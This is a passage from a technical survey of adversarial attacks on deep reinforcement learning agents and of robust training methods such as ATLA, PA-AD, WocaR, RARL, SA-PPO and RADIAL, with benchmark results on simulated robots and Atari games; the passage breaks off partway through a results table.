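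Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, trained on a more harmful attack. FGSM, as Huang and colleagues used it, makes the agent's favorite action less likely, but the agent may then choose something almost as good. Pattanaik's attack instead raises the probability of the worst action a_w, the one with the lowest Q-value, by minimizing

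J(s) = −log π(a_w | s).

The attack computes the gradient of J, tries several random step lengths along it, and keeps the perturbed observation that leads to the action with the lowest Q-value. For agents with continuous actions, the attack instead follows the gradient of the Q-value from a second network, the critic.

Pattanaik and colleagues retrained agents on two simple control tasks and on the Hopper and HalfCheetah robots. Retraining took as many steps as the original training, 1 million on Hopper and 2 million on HalfCheetah, and the ordinary agents used for comparison trained for the same number of steps. The retrained agents coped better when the physics changed, for example when a cart was heavier or the pole it balanced was longer. But Pattanaik and colleagues did not report how the retrained agents performed under attack, so their results are not evidence that retraining defends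 against attacks.

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained PPO agents on a critic-based attack and then tested them against six attacks. On Hopper, with ε = 0.075, the retrained agent was almost immune to the critic-based attack, which cut its reward only from 2,755 to 2,681, compared with a drop from 3,167 to 1,464 for an ordinary PPO agent. But their learned attacker, which was stronger, cut the retrained agent's reward to 291, below the 636 that the ordinary agent earned under the same kind of attack.

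Training on a fixed attack can give some protection against other attacks. Sun and colleagues trained agents for the Atari game BankHeist with A2C, a close relative of A3C. At ε = 3/255, their learned attack PA-AD cut an ordinary agent's score from 1,228 to 284. An agent trained on FGSM scored 521 under PA-AD, but its clean score was 948, 23% lower than the ordinary agent's.

The protection is narrow because the agent learns the best response to one particular sensor error. If the attacker's rule ν never changes, the agent faces an ordinary problem with unreliable sensors, known as a *partially observable MDP*, in which ν(ŝ | s) is the probability of receiving the reading ŝ in state s. Suppose an attacker always shows the ball in Pong two pixels too low. The agent can learn to aim two pixels higher, which cancels the attack. If a new attacker then shows the ball two pixels too high, the agent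 will miss by four pixels, twice the error of an agent that had never trained under attack.

### ATLA: an attacker that learns with the agent

*Alternating training with learned adversaries*, or ATLA, keeps changing the attack so that the agent cannot settle on one correction. Finding the worst attack on a fixed policy is itself a reinforcement learning problem, as described above, so Zhang and colleagues train a second network as the attacker. One round has four steps:

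1. Freeze the agent and let the attacker play against it. The attacker receives the true state s and outputs a perturbation Δ, and the program clips s + Δ to the allowed set B(s). The agent acts on the resulting observation ŝ and earns r. The attacker stores (s, Δ, −r, s′).
2. Update the attacker with PPO on these records. Perturbations that led to low rewards for the agent become more likely.
3. Freeze the attacker and let the agent play on the observations that the attacker falsifies. The agent stores (ŝ, a, r, ŝ′).
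4. Update the agent with PPO on its own records, then start again.

The agent has to learn from the false observations ŝ, even though the true states are also available in the simulator. Zhang and colleagues got worse results when they used the true states to train the agent.

Memory can also help, because a false reading that is convincing on its own may not be convincing as part of a sequence. In the grid world where the attacker reports a neighboring square, a planning program that used past observations found a policy that almost canceled the attack's effect. Zhang and colleagues therefore also gave the agent an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next. Memory did not protect the agent without the adversarial training, however, and an ordinary PPO agent with an LSTM fell to −886 on HalfCheetah.

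ATLA's own contribution varies by robot. On Hopper and on Walker2d, a two-legged walker, ATLA with memory did better under the most damaging attack (1,224 and 3,219) than the penalty-based SA-PPO (1,076 and 2,908). On Ant, ATLA earned only 33 without memory and 716 with it, while SA-PPO earned 2,511. Adding a similar penalty to ATLA raised its result on Ant to 3,765. One likely reason ATLA did poorly on Ant without the penalty is that Ant's observation is large, which makes it hard for the attacker to learn damaging perturbations. The agent then gains little from training against it.

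ATLA agents trained for 5 million steps on the three smaller robots, compared with 2 million for ordinary PPO agents. Both trained for 10 million steps on Ant. The evaluation also took a lot of computation. For each method on each robot, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents, selected the one with median robustness, and trained 100 to 200 attackers with different settings against it.

### PA-AD: choosing a direction in action space first

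Sun and colleagues' PA-AD makes the attacker's search smaller by splitting it between a "director", which learns by trial and error, and an "actor", which computes the perturbation. If the agent samples its actions from a probability distribution, the director chooses a direction in which to shift that distribution.

Suppose the agent's probabilities for up, stay and down are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The director might choose the direction (−1, 0, 1), which moves probability from up to down. The components sum to zero because the probabilities must still sum to one. The actor then uses the policy's gradients to look for the false observation within the budget that pushes the probabilities as far as possible in that direction. If the agent always takes its preferred action, the director chooses a target action instead. For a robot, the target is a set of motor commands, and the actor looks for the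 observation that produces the commands closest to it.

The director only has to search over directions, not sizes of push, because Sun and colleagues prove that some optimal attack always pushes the policy as far as the budget allows in its chosen direction. For an Atari game, that can leave a choice among at most 18 actions. The guarantee assumes that the actor solves its part exactly, but in practice the actor uses an approximation such as FGSM.

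PA-ATLA is ATLA with PA-AD as the training attacker. The table gives the average reward per episode over 50 episodes with no attack, under the learned attacker of Zhang and colleagues, and under PA-AD. The stronger of these two attacks did at least as much damage as any other attack in these tests. In the table, "ATLA" means the version with memory and the added penalty. The figures for the agent trained on the fixed critic-based attack come from Zhang and colleagues, and the rest come from Sun and colleagues.

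| Robot and budget | Training method | No attack | Learned attacker | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, ε = 0.075 | PPO | 3,167 | 636 | 160 |
| | Fixed attack | 2,755 | 291 | not tested |
| | SA-PPO | 3,705 | 1,076 | 856 |
| | ATLA | 3,291 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
| | PA-ATLA | 3,449 | 1,529 | 2,521 |
| Walker2d, ε = 0.05 | PPO | 4,472 | 1,086 | 804 |
| | Fixed attack | 4,058 | 733 | not tested |
| | SA-PPO | 4,487 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
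| | ATLA | 3,842 | 3,663 | 1,224 |
| | PA-ATLA | 4,178 | 3,450 | 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah, ε = 0.15 | PPO | 7,117 | −660 | −356 |
| | Fixed attack | 5,241 | 447 | not tested |
| | SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
| | ATLA | 6,157 | 5,058 | 2,576 |
| | PA-ATLA | 6,289 | 4,872 | 3,840 |
| Ant, ε = 0.15 | PPO | 5,687 | −872 | −2,580 |
| | Fixed attack | 3,469 | −672 | not tested |
| | SA-PPO | 4,292 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
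| | ATLA | 5,359 | 3,765 | 220 |
| | PA-ATLA | 5,469 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

Agents adapt to the attacker they train with, even when that attacker keeps learning. ATLA scored 71 to 243 points higher than PA-ATLA under the learned attacker on all four robots, but PA-ATLA scored 1,024 to 2,766 points higher under PA-AD. ATLA's result on Ant looked strong in 2021, then fell from 3,765 to 220 under a better attacker developed later. PA-ATLA had the highest minimum reward under attack on every robot, but it still lost 39 to 56% of its clean reward, and a new attacker could cause a sharp drop like ATLA's.

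PA-AD is also more practical to train against than the earlier learned attacker, because it needs less tuning and trains faster. Sun and colleagues tried 216 combinations of settings for each attacker on an ordinary Walker2d agent. With the earlier attacker, only one combination brought the agent's reward below 2,000, and most left it above 4,000. With PA-AD, about a fifth brought it below 2,000. An attacker that works only after hundreds of trials is hard to use inside a training loop. Training one PA-AD attacker on a single graphics card took 1.4 hours on HalfCheetah and 3.8 hours on Ant, compared with 1.8 and 4.9 hours for the earlier one.

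Sun and colleagues also say that PA-ATLA needs fewer training steps than ATLA, but their results only partly support this. With 2 million steps on the smaller robots and 5 million on Ant, PA-ATLA clearly beat an ATLA agent trained for the same number of steps. Under PA-AD, however, it matched the fully trained ATLA agent only on Ant. On Hopper, the shorter training cut PA-ATLA's reward under PA-AD from 2,521 to 1,024.

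### WocaR: estimating the worst case without an attacker

*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun et al., 2022) introduced WocaR (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning), which trains the agent without an attacker. WocaR trains an extra network to estimate how much reward the agent would still collect if a perfect attacker interfered at every future step. The agent then learns to prefer actions with high estimates.

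The method first works out which actions an attacker could cause in a state,

A_adv(s) = {a : π(ŝ) = a for some ŝ in B(s)}.

The worst-case value then satisfies

Q_worst(s, a) = E[r + γ · min over a′ in A_adv(s′) of Q_worst(s′, a′)].

Ordinary Q-learning has the same form, but takes the maximum over all actions because it assumes the agent will choose the best one. Here the attacker chooses from the actions it can make the agent take.

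In the two-input example from the beginning, an attacker can shift the agent's gap of 0.05 between up and down by up to 2.5ε. At ε = 0.01 the gap stays positive, so only up is reachable. At ε = 0.03 both actions are reachable. If the worst-case values are 10 for up and 2 for down, the future term is γ · 10 at ε = 0.01 and γ · 2 at ε = 0.03.

The calculation needs no extra experience, because the agent has already recorded its states, actions and rewards, and finding A_adv requires only the policy network. For a deep network, WocaR computes upper and lower bounds on the output of each layer for all inputs in B(s). These bounds are loose, so they can include actions that no attacker could cause, which makes the estimate too pessimistic. In theory, the estimate is therefore a lower bound on the true worst case. In practice, this is not guaranteed, because a neural network has to learn the values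 and, with continuous actions, WocaR finds the minimum only approximately. Liang and colleagues checked that the estimate rose and fell with the reward under PA-AD during training.

Training combines three losses,

L = L_RL + κ₁ · L_worst + κ₂ · L_reg.

L_RL is the loss of the underlying algorithm, L_worst favors actions with a high worst-case value, and L_reg penalizes strong reactions to small input changes, mostly in states where a wrong action would greatly reduce the return. The weights κ₁ and κ₂ set how much clean return to risk for robustness. L_worst is needed because L_reg alone does not teach the agent to avoid situations where small errors are dangerous. For example, if two routes lead home and one passes close to a bomb, even a small error on that route can be fatal, so the agent should learn to take the other one.

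Liang and colleagues report that WocaR achieved about 20% more reward than PA-ATLA on Walker2d under the strongest attack, with roughly half the training steps and half the time. WocaR needed 50% of ATLA's steps on the three smaller robots and 75% on Ant. It also works with a DQN on Atari games, where training an attacker alongside the agent requires especially heavy computation. In BankHeist, with ε = 3/255, the PA-AD attack reduced an ordinary DQN's reward from 1,308 to 102 and WocaR's from 1,220 to 754. The reward of SA-DQN, the DQN counterpart of SA-PPO, fell from 1,245 to 489. WocaR took about 18 hours to train on BankHeist, and SA-DQN took about 35.

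On Walker2d, the PA-ATLA agent learned to hop on one leg, while the WocaR agent lowered its body. Liang and colleagues suggest that the hopping may be a sign of overfitting to one attacker. That is possible, but a difference in gait is weak evidence. WocaR's explicit estimate of the worst case also does not always beat a simple penalty like the one in SA-PPO. In the HalfCheetah comparison by Chen and colleagues, SA-PPO did better than WocaR at every attack budget.

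### When the attacker is too strong

All these methods train against the most damaging attack they can find or estimate, which can prevent the agent from learning. An agent learns by comparing the rewards of different actions, so it can't tell which are better if the attack makes them all fail. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi et al., 2026) illustrates the problem with a narrow bridge. On open ground, the agent can recover even when an attacker hides nearly everything from it. On the bridge, the same attack makes crossing practically impossible, however long the agent trains. The agent should learn to take another route if there is one, but otherwise training fails. Using a weaker attack everywhere would solve this problem but teach the agent little on open ground.

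Their solution is to adjust the attack to the situation. Let Q*(s, a) be the best return achievable without an attack, and Q*_worst(s, a) the best achievable under the worst attack allowed. An attack ξ is *α-reward-preserving* if a policy adapted to it can still achieve

Q*_ξ(s, a) ≥ Q*_worst(s, a) + α · [Q*(s, a) − Q*_worst(s, a)].

If the clean value is 100 and the worst-case value is 20, an attack with α = 0.3 must leave an achievable return of at least 44. Setting α = 0 allows every attack within the budget, while α = 1 allows only attacks that do not reduce the achievable return.

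The value of α also affects how cautious the agent becomes. Roughly, the agent should switch to a safer action when the gain in worst-case return exceeds α/(1 − α) times the loss in return without an attack. At α = 0.3, giving up 10 points of clean return is worthwhile if the worst case improves by more than about 4.3 points. Schott and colleagues show the effect in a small grid world where the attacker changes the agent's movements rather than its observations. Standard worst-case planning made the agent too cautious to take the path to the goal, but the agent reached the goal when planning with α = 0.3.

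For deep networks, the method separates the direction of a perturbation from its size η. A learned critic, Q((s, a), η), estimates the return at different sizes, so the attack can be made weaker where the agent has little room for error. Schott and colleagues report that policies trained with intermediate values of α were robust to a wide range of perturbation sizes, kept their clean performance, and did better than policies trained with fixed or random sizes.

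The results on the walking robots suggest that the problem is not serious at the usual budgets. Zhang and colleagues found that ATLA reliably converged, although it needed more steps and sometimes a stronger incentive to explore. PA-ATLA trained against a stronger attacker and still had a higher clean reward than ATLA on all four robots. The objection is stronger at larger budgets and in tasks with a passage the agent cannot avoid. Reward-preserving training weakens the attack in those cases, but a real attacker has no reason to hold back, so the agent may have had no practice in saving what little reward the full attack leaves. If the critic overestimates what the agent can still achieve, the attack can also become too strong to learn from again.

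## Training against disturbed actions and forces

An agent with perfect sensor readings can still fail if a gust of wind, a heavier load or an attacker who alters its motor commands prevents its body from moving as the agent intended. Most research on this problem concerns robots that train in a simulator and then work in the real world, where masses and friction differ. The methods also apply to deliberate attacks, because they train the agent against the worst disturbance they can find.

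### RARL: an opponent that pushes the robot

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) trains a second agent whose only task is to make the first one fail by pushing it. The method, known as RARL, is based on the idea that an error in the simulator's physics acts like an extra force. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, for example, the robot moves as if something were pushing against its feet. A policy that withstands many different pushes should therefore also cope with changes in mass and friction that its designers did not specify.

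The agent μ and the adversary ν both observe the true state. They act at the same time, and whatever reward the agent earns, the adversary loses. This makes it a zero-sum game, in which the agent's objective is

max over μ of min over ν of E[Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ)],

where aₜ is the agent's action and bₜ the adversary's force. At an *equilibrium*, neither side can do better by changing only its own policy. Computing one exactly would be far too expensive for a robot, so RARL alternates in the way ATLA later did. It updates the agent with TRPO against a frozen adversary, then updates the adversary against a frozen agent, and repeats.

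The designer decides where the adversary may push. It pushes Hopper's foot, both of Walker2d's feet, HalfCheetah's torso and feet, and the center of the pole in the inverted pendulum, where the pole is hinged to a cart. If the cart is still and the pole already tilts, the adversary learns to tilt it further. If the cart is moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary learns to push in the direction of travel, so the cart has to speed up to keep the pole from falling and may run out of track. A push the other way would do less harm because the cart could slow down.

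Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with RARL and 50 with TRPO alone. Training against the adversary reduced clean return only slightly or not at all. RARL's best policy had a higher return than TRPO's on HalfCheetah (5,444 against 5,093) and Walker2d (5,854 against 5,418), and a slightly lower one on Hopper (3,590 against 3,614). When the robot's mass or the floor's friction changed at test time, the RARL policies generally kept more of their reward. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, this also held for most combinations of mass and friction changes.

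RARL policies also did better when a new adversary was trained against each frozen policy. But that adversary pushed the same body parts as the one used in training, so the test does not show how the robot would respond to pushes elsewhere.

### Changing the physics directly

Abdullah, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning*, let the adversary alter the simulator's settings instead of applying forces. If θ stands for the policy's weights and φ for settings such as density and friction, the method looks for

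max over θ of min over φ of E[return], subject to W(φ) ≤ ε.

W(φ) measures how far the altered physics, φ, departs from the original, φ₀, as the average squared *Wasserstein distance* between their distributions of next states. Moving a probability m over a distance d adds m·d² to the squared distance. A limit of 0.01 on W(φ) therefore allows an error of 0.1 every time, or an error of 1 in one case out of a hundred.

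The method approximates the limit by

½ · (φ − φ₀)ᵀ H (φ − φ₀) ≤ ε,

where the matrix H records how strongly the settings affect the next state. It tries small random changes to φ to find the direction in which the return falls fastest, and moves φ toward the worst point the limit allows. It then trains the policy there with PPO and starts again. Abdullah and colleagues had first tried a neural network as the altered physics, but the adversary found impossible worlds, such as one in which a pole changed its angle without any angular velocity.

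On HalfCheetah, the adversary controlled 21 settings. Abdullah and colleagues report that their method earned higher average returns under unfamiliar physics than PPO, TRPO, RARL and a method that trains against disturbed actions. The comparison favors their method because it trained on changes to the same kinds of settings that the tests varied, while RARL trained only on forces. The limit is also an average over states that an agent visits when it acts at random, so it may allow large errors in states that only a skilled agent reaches.

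### Two models of a disturbed action

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, defined two models in which the adversary interferes with the action itself. In the *probabilistic action-robust MDP*, the adversary takes over with probability α at each step and chooses the action:

(1 − α) · π(a | s) + α · ν(a | s).

This resembles an occasional sudden shove. In the *noisy action-robust MDP*, the adversary interferes at every step but only partly, and the robot carries out

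(1 − α) · a + α · b,

where a is the agent's command and b the adversary's. This is closer to a constant load, such as extra weight.

Suppose an agent has to choose between a ledge and a safe path, and the adversary takes over with probability α = 0.1 once the agent is on its way. The ledge pays 10, but the agent falls and receives −100 if the adversary acts. The path pays 5, or 0 if the adversary acts. Without discounting, the two values are

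ledge: 0.9 · 10 + 0.1 · (−100) = −1,

path: 0.9 · 5 + 0.1 · 0 = 4.5.

An ordinary agent takes the ledge for the reward of 10, while a robust one takes the path. The ledge is the better choice only if α is below 1/21, or about 4.8%.

If the adversary could also act at the junction, it would send the agent to the ledge 10% of the time, whichever route the agent picked. Choosing the path would still be better, with a value of 3.95 compared with −1 for the ledge. The same reasoning applies to every step in the probabilistic model. The adversary's move does not depend on the agent's move at that step, so the agent can take the action with the highest robust value and does not need to randomize.

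The noisy model differs in that an agent can do better by randomizing its commands. Tessler and colleagues give an example with one state, commands between −1 and 1, and a reward equal to the square of the executed action. With α = 0.1, if an agent always commands 1, the worst disturbance reduces the executed action to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, for a reward of 0.64. An agent that picks 1 or −1 by a coin toss gets at least 0.81 on average, because the adversary doesn't know which command the agent picked.

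Both models need only one number, α, instead of a list of possible masses and frictions. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023), which uses the probabilistic model, relates it to limits on *total variation distance*, under which the adversary can change the probability of any set of actions by at most α. This keeps the threat model simple but excludes some real threats, such as a motor that fails completely and permanently.

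For robots, Tessler and colleagues added an adversary network to DDPG, an algorithm that uses a critic to train a network that outputs actions. They tuned the settings on Hopper. The probabilistic model worked best with α between 0.1 and 0.15. The noisy model's results could change greatly with small changes in the settings. On most of the other robots, both models beat ordinary DDPG when the mass changed or random actions replaced some of the agent's own. They often beat it without any disturbance too. These tests support robustness to modeling errors, but random actions are a much weaker test than an attacker that learns.

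### The 2025 method: evaluating the worst disturbance without training an adversary

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, removed the adversary network. Their attacker adds a disturbance δ to the agent's action, with no component larger than ε. A special critic estimates the return if the worst disturbance strikes at every future step:

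Q_adv(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[min over |δ| ≤ ε of Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ)],

where a′ is the policy's next action. WocaR uses a similar calculation for observation attacks.

Suppose a steering command of 0.5 is worth 10, every command from 0.6 to 0.8 is worth 8, and a command of 0.4 is worth 0 because it takes the car off the road. An ordinary agent picks 0.5. If a disturbance can shift the command by up to ε = 0.1, the worst case is 0 for a command of 0.5 and 8 for a command of 0.7, so the robust agent picks 0.7.

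Nie and colleagues prove that repeating this evaluation and then improving the policy leads to the best robust policy, provided that each step is exact. With neural networks the steps are approximate. Their OA-TD3 builds on TD3, a more stable successor to DDPG, and works as follows:

1. Collect experience without an attacker and use it to train TD3's ordinary critics and the worst-case critic. PGD searches for the worst δ.
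2. Compute the direction in which each type of critic would change the policy.
3. If the two directions conflict, remove from each the part that opposes the other.
4. Update the policy with a weighted average of the two, which balances clean return against robustness.

OA-PPO, a version for PPO, combines the two objectives in PPO's update. The experiments used five walking robots and two simpler control problems, Bipedal Walker and Lunar Lander. The baselines for OA-TD3 included ordinary TD3, TD3 with random noise added to its actions during training, and the two models of Tessler and colleagues, but not RARL.

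The table gives the average return on four robots. The "ordinary critic" attack picks the disturbance with the lowest ordinary Q-value, and the "worst-case critic" attack picks the one with the lowest Q_adv. Each attack uses a critic trained for the policy it attacks. The action-robust rows show the better of the two models in each test.

| Robot | Training method | No attack | Ordinary critic | Worst-case critic |
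|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | TD3 | 5,548 | 3,435 | 719 |
| | TD3 with noise | 5,330 | 3,283 | 2,130 |
| | Action-robust MDPs | 705 | 184 | 56 |
| | OA-TD3 | 6,228 | 4,928 | 2,853 |
| Walker2d | TD3 | 3,953 | 1,938 | 740 |
| | TD3 with noise | 3,830 | 3,189 | 1,064 |
| | Action-robust MDPs | 2,616 | 2,389 | 1,070 |
| | OA-TD3 | 4,725 | 4,006 | 1,172 |
| Hopper | TD3 | 3,155 | 1,110 | 621 |
| | TD3 with noise | 2,887 | 1,149 | 778 |
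| | Action-robust MDPs | 2,865 | 2,381 | 806 |
| | OA-TD3 | 3,618 | 2,554 | 914 |
| HalfCheetah | TD3 | 9,745 | 5,984 | 2,941 |
| | TD3 with noise | 11,167 | 6,379 | 2,902 |
| | Action-robust MDPs | 1,461 | 1,323 | 676 |
| | OA-TD3 | 12,088 | 7,786 | 3,228 |

OA-TD3 has the highest average in every column, including the clean return, but its advantage under the strongest attack is modest. On Walker2d, it beats the next-best method by 102 points, with reported errors of more than 200 on both results. The attack also cuts OA-TD3's clean return by 54% on Ant and by 73 to 75% on the other three robots. OA-PPO makes a bigger difference on Hopper, where it earns 2,575 under the strongest attack, compared with 1,473 for ordinary PPO.

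That attack may miss the same disturbances as the defense, because its critic learns by the same rule and relies on the same approximate search for δ. An attacker trained separately by reinforcement learning would be a useful check, as PA-AD was for ATLA.

### Convergence and opponents that are too strong

Alternating training may not converge. In the one-state example with the squared reward, suppose the agent commands 1. The adversary's best reply is −1, which lowers the reward to 0.64. The agent's best reply is then also −1, which raises the reward to 1, and the adversary switches to 1. This cycle can repeat forever without reaching the coin toss between 1 and −1 that guarantees 0.81. OA-TD3 has no adversary network to alternate with, but its policy cannot randomize either, because it gives a single action for each state.

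Tessler and colleagues prove that a suitable form of alternation does converge in the probabilistic model when tables store the policies and values. Each round computes the agent's best reply exactly, then moves the adversary's policy a fraction η of the way toward its most damaging action. The error in the value shrinks each round by at least the factor

1 − η + γη.

With γ = 0.99, the error halves within about 69 rounds if η = 1, and within about 693 if η = 0.1. This guarantee no longer applies with neural networks, because the agent takes only a few gradient steps per round instead of computing an exact best reply. Performance fell when the adversary got more updates than the agent, although in theory it should not matter which side gets more. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the agent may have had too few updates, or may have settled early on a poor policy.

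According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), RARL's adversary can learn faster than the agent, which leads to overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training. Later methods added stability conditions from control theory, which require extra tuning and computation. Letting the adversary disturb only the actions also limits its power, but the paper describes this as less suitable for lasting changes in the physics.

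Even if training converges, an opponent that is too strong can make the agent overcautious. If the agent actually slips on the ledge 1% of the time, the ledge is worth 8.9 and the path 4.95. An agent trained at α = 0.1 still takes the path, which loses it almost 4 points on average. If the path did not exist and standing still gave a reward of 0, the same agent would not move.

On some tasks, a strong adversary can prevent learning altogether. Tessler and colleagues found that the probabilistic model did worse than ordinary DDPG on the inverted pendulum, and suggest that the adversary may have made balancing the pole impossible. The same problem could explain the very low clean returns of the action-robust models on Ant and HalfCheetah in the 2025 tests. Poor tuning could also explain them, since Tessler and colleagues mostly found that their models improved clean return.

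### Protection against observation attacks

None of the experiments on RARL, the Wasserstein method, the two action-robust models or the 2025 method included an observation attack, so they give no direct evidence that robustness to forces or disturbed actions extends to such attacks.

Training against disturbed actions would give some protection against false observations if they could change the policy's commands only slightly. For example, if a policy tolerates any disturbance of up to 0.1 in each motor command, and no false observation within the attacker's budget can move a command by more than 0.08, then the attack amounts to a disturbance the policy already tolerates. But this training does not by itself limit how strongly the network reacts to a false observation. The agent also learns to recover from a push by reading its true position and speed, which is the information an observation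 attack falsifies.

There is some evidence for the opposite direction, since the agents that Pattanaik and colleagues retrained on false observations coped better with altered physics. This makes a link between the two kinds of robustness plausible, but it does not show that an agent trained against pushes can withstand false readings.

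## Making the policy less sensitive to small input changes

An observation attack works only if a small change in the input causes a large change in the agent's behavior. Training on attacked observations reduces this sensitivity indirectly. A more direct defense is to measure the sensitivity during training and penalize it in the loss.

The two-input agent from the beginning has the gap x₁ − 1.5·x₂. At (0.5, 0.3) with ε = 0.03, an attacker can lower this gap from 0.05 to −0.025, which flips the action. A less sensitive agent might have the gap 0.4·x₁ − 0.2·x₂, which is 0.14 at the same point. The attacker can lower it by only 0.6 · 0.03 = 0.018, to 0.122, so no attack within the budget can change this agent's action there.

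The gap has to be large compared with the sum of the sizes of the weights. Shrinking the weights alone doesn't achieve this. Halving both weights of the first agent halves the damage but also halves the gap, so the action still flips once ε exceeds 0.02. In a deep network, the effect of each input varies from state to state, so the training algorithm has to estimate or bound the worst case around every state it visits.

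### The penalties in SA-PPO and SA-DQN

The paper that defined the SA-MDP also introduced SA-PPO and SA-DQN. In it, Zhang and colleagues proved a limit on the damage any attack can do to a policy. If V(s) is the policy's value without an attack and Ṽ(s) its value under the optimal adversary, then in every state

V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ α · max over s and ŝ in B(s) of D_TV(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ)).

D_TV is the total variation distance between the action probabilities with and without the false observation. The constant α depends only on the rewards and the discount factor. If no false observation within the budget changes the action probabilities much, no attack can lower the value much, even if the attacker plans ahead.

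The bound is too loose to serve as a guarantee. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found a small error in α and corrected it to

α = 2·R_max / (1 − γ)²,

where R_max is the size of the largest reward. At γ = 0.99 this is 20,000·R_max, about 1% more than the original constant. But if rewards are never negative, a policy has at most 100·R_max to lose, so the bound is informative only when the distance stays below 0.005 in every state. Its main use is to justify a penalty.

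Total variation distance is hard to compute for most distributions, so SA-PPO penalizes the KL divergence, a related measure that limits it from above. Suppose a robot draws its motor commands from a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and a covariance Σ that does not depend on the state. The penalty is then

½ · Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)),

where the first sum runs over the states the agent visited. For one motor with a standard deviation of 0.2, a false observation that moves the mean command from 0.5 to 0.6 costs ½ · (0.1/0.2)² = 0.125. A weight κ, which Zhang and colleagues picked from six values between 0.003 and 1, sets how much this counts against the reward.

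A DQN needs a different penalty because, as with FGSM, its choice of action gives no useful gradient. If a* is the action with the highest Q-value in the true state, SA-DQN adds

Σₛ max{ max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c }.

The inner part measures the most by which another action's value can exceed that of a*. At ε = 0.03, it is 0.025 for the first two-input agent and −0.122 for the second. With c = 0.1, training would push the first agent's values apart and leave the second agent's unchanged, because the value of the second agent's a* is already higher than any other action's by more than c in the worst case.

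### Finding the worst observation during training

Both penalties contain a maximum over all false observations within the budget, and the algorithm has to find this maximum again as the network changes. One option is to search with gradients. PGD works for SA-DQN, but the SA-PPO penalty has a gradient of zero at the true observation, so a search that starts there never moves. Zhang and colleagues therefore add random noise to each gradient step, a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Any such search can miss the worst observation and make the policy look safer than it is.

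The other option is to calculate limits on the network's outputs that no observation within the budget can exceed. *Interval bound propagation* does this by passing ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If x₁ = 0.5 and ε = 0.03, the first layer receives the range from 0.47 to 0.53. A layer that adds up weighted inputs scales the width of each range in proportion to the sizes of its weights. A ReLU replaces any negative end of a range with zero. The final ranges contain every output that an attacker could cause within the budget.

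Interval bounds take little compute to calculate, but they can be very loose because they don't account for several parts of the network reading the same input. Suppose Q(up) = x₁ + 2 and Q(down) = x₁ + 1.95, and the attacker can move x₁ anywhere between 0.47 and 0.53. Up is always better by 0.05, whatever value the attacker picks. But the intervals are 2.47 to 2.53 for up and 2.42 to 2.48 for down, which overlap, so they can't show that up is always better. They overlap because the calculation treats x₁ as if it could be low for one action and high for the other at the same time.

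*Convex relaxation* avoids much of this by tracking how each quantity depends on the inputs. It replaces each ReLU with straight lines that enclose it. For instance, if a ReLU's input z can range from −1 to 3, its output lies between 0 and 0.75·(z + 1). In the example with two Q-values, the shared x₁ cancels and the bound on the gap is exactly 0.05. Zhang and colleagues minimize such an upper bound on the penalty, which limits how large the true penalty can be.

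The calculated bound does not always give better results. On all three robots tested with SA-PPO, agents trained with SGLD performed better under the strongest attack than those trained with convex relaxation. On Humanoid, a simulated human body described by 376 numbers, the SGLD agents scored 6,074 and the convex relaxation agents 4,690. With SA-DQN, convex relaxation did better. In RoadRunner at ε = 1/255, the agent trained with it scored about 44,700 under attack, compared with about 20,400 for the PGD-trained agent.

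### RADIAL: penalizing overlap where it matters

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, proposed RADIAL, which builds its loss from the cheaper interval bounds:

L = κ · L_ordinary + (1 − κ) · L_adv.

For a DQN that took action a in state s, L_adv is the average over recorded steps of

Σ_y D(s, y) · max(0, Q_high(s, y) − Q_low(s, a) + ½·D(s, y)).

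Here y is any other action, Q_high and Q_low are the ends of the intervals, and D(s, y) is how much higher Q(s, a) is than Q(s, y), or zero if it is not. The second factor measures how much the two intervals overlap, with a required margin of half the difference between the Q-values. The first factor gives overlap more weight when the wrong action has a much lower Q-value.

In the last example, up was better than down by 0.05 and the intervals overlapped by 0.01. The loss is 0.05 · (0.01 + 0.025), or about 0.002. Suppose instead that the ball in Pong is about to pass, up is worth 1, down is worth 0, and the attacker can move either value by 0.3. Up is then worth at least 0.7 and down at most 0.3, so the intervals don't overlap, but the gap of 0.4 is smaller than the required margin of 0.5. The loss is 1 · (0.3 − 0.7 + 0.5) = 0.1, more than 50 times as large.

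According to Oikarinen and colleagues, SA-DQN requires the same margin of 1 everywhere, so when two actions are almost equally good, the network has to exaggerate the difference. They found that an SA-DQN agent consistently overestimated its Q-values during an episode of Freeway. The fixed margin may also explain why SA-DQN depends on tight bounds. When they trained it with interval bounds on BankHeist, the agent scored 0 even without an attack.

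For PPO, RADIAL uses the bounds to compute the loss as if the attacker gave every action that turned out better than expected its lowest possible probability, and every other action its highest. This is an upper bound on the loss under attack, and minimizing it raises the lowest probability of good actions and lowers the highest probability of bad ones.

### Results on Atari games and robots

The table gives average scores from Oikarinen and colleagues' tests on Atari. The attack is 10-step PGD on every frame, and both defenses used ε = 1/255 in training.

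| Game | Training method | No attack | ε = 1/255 | ε = 3/255 | ε = 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −20.9 |
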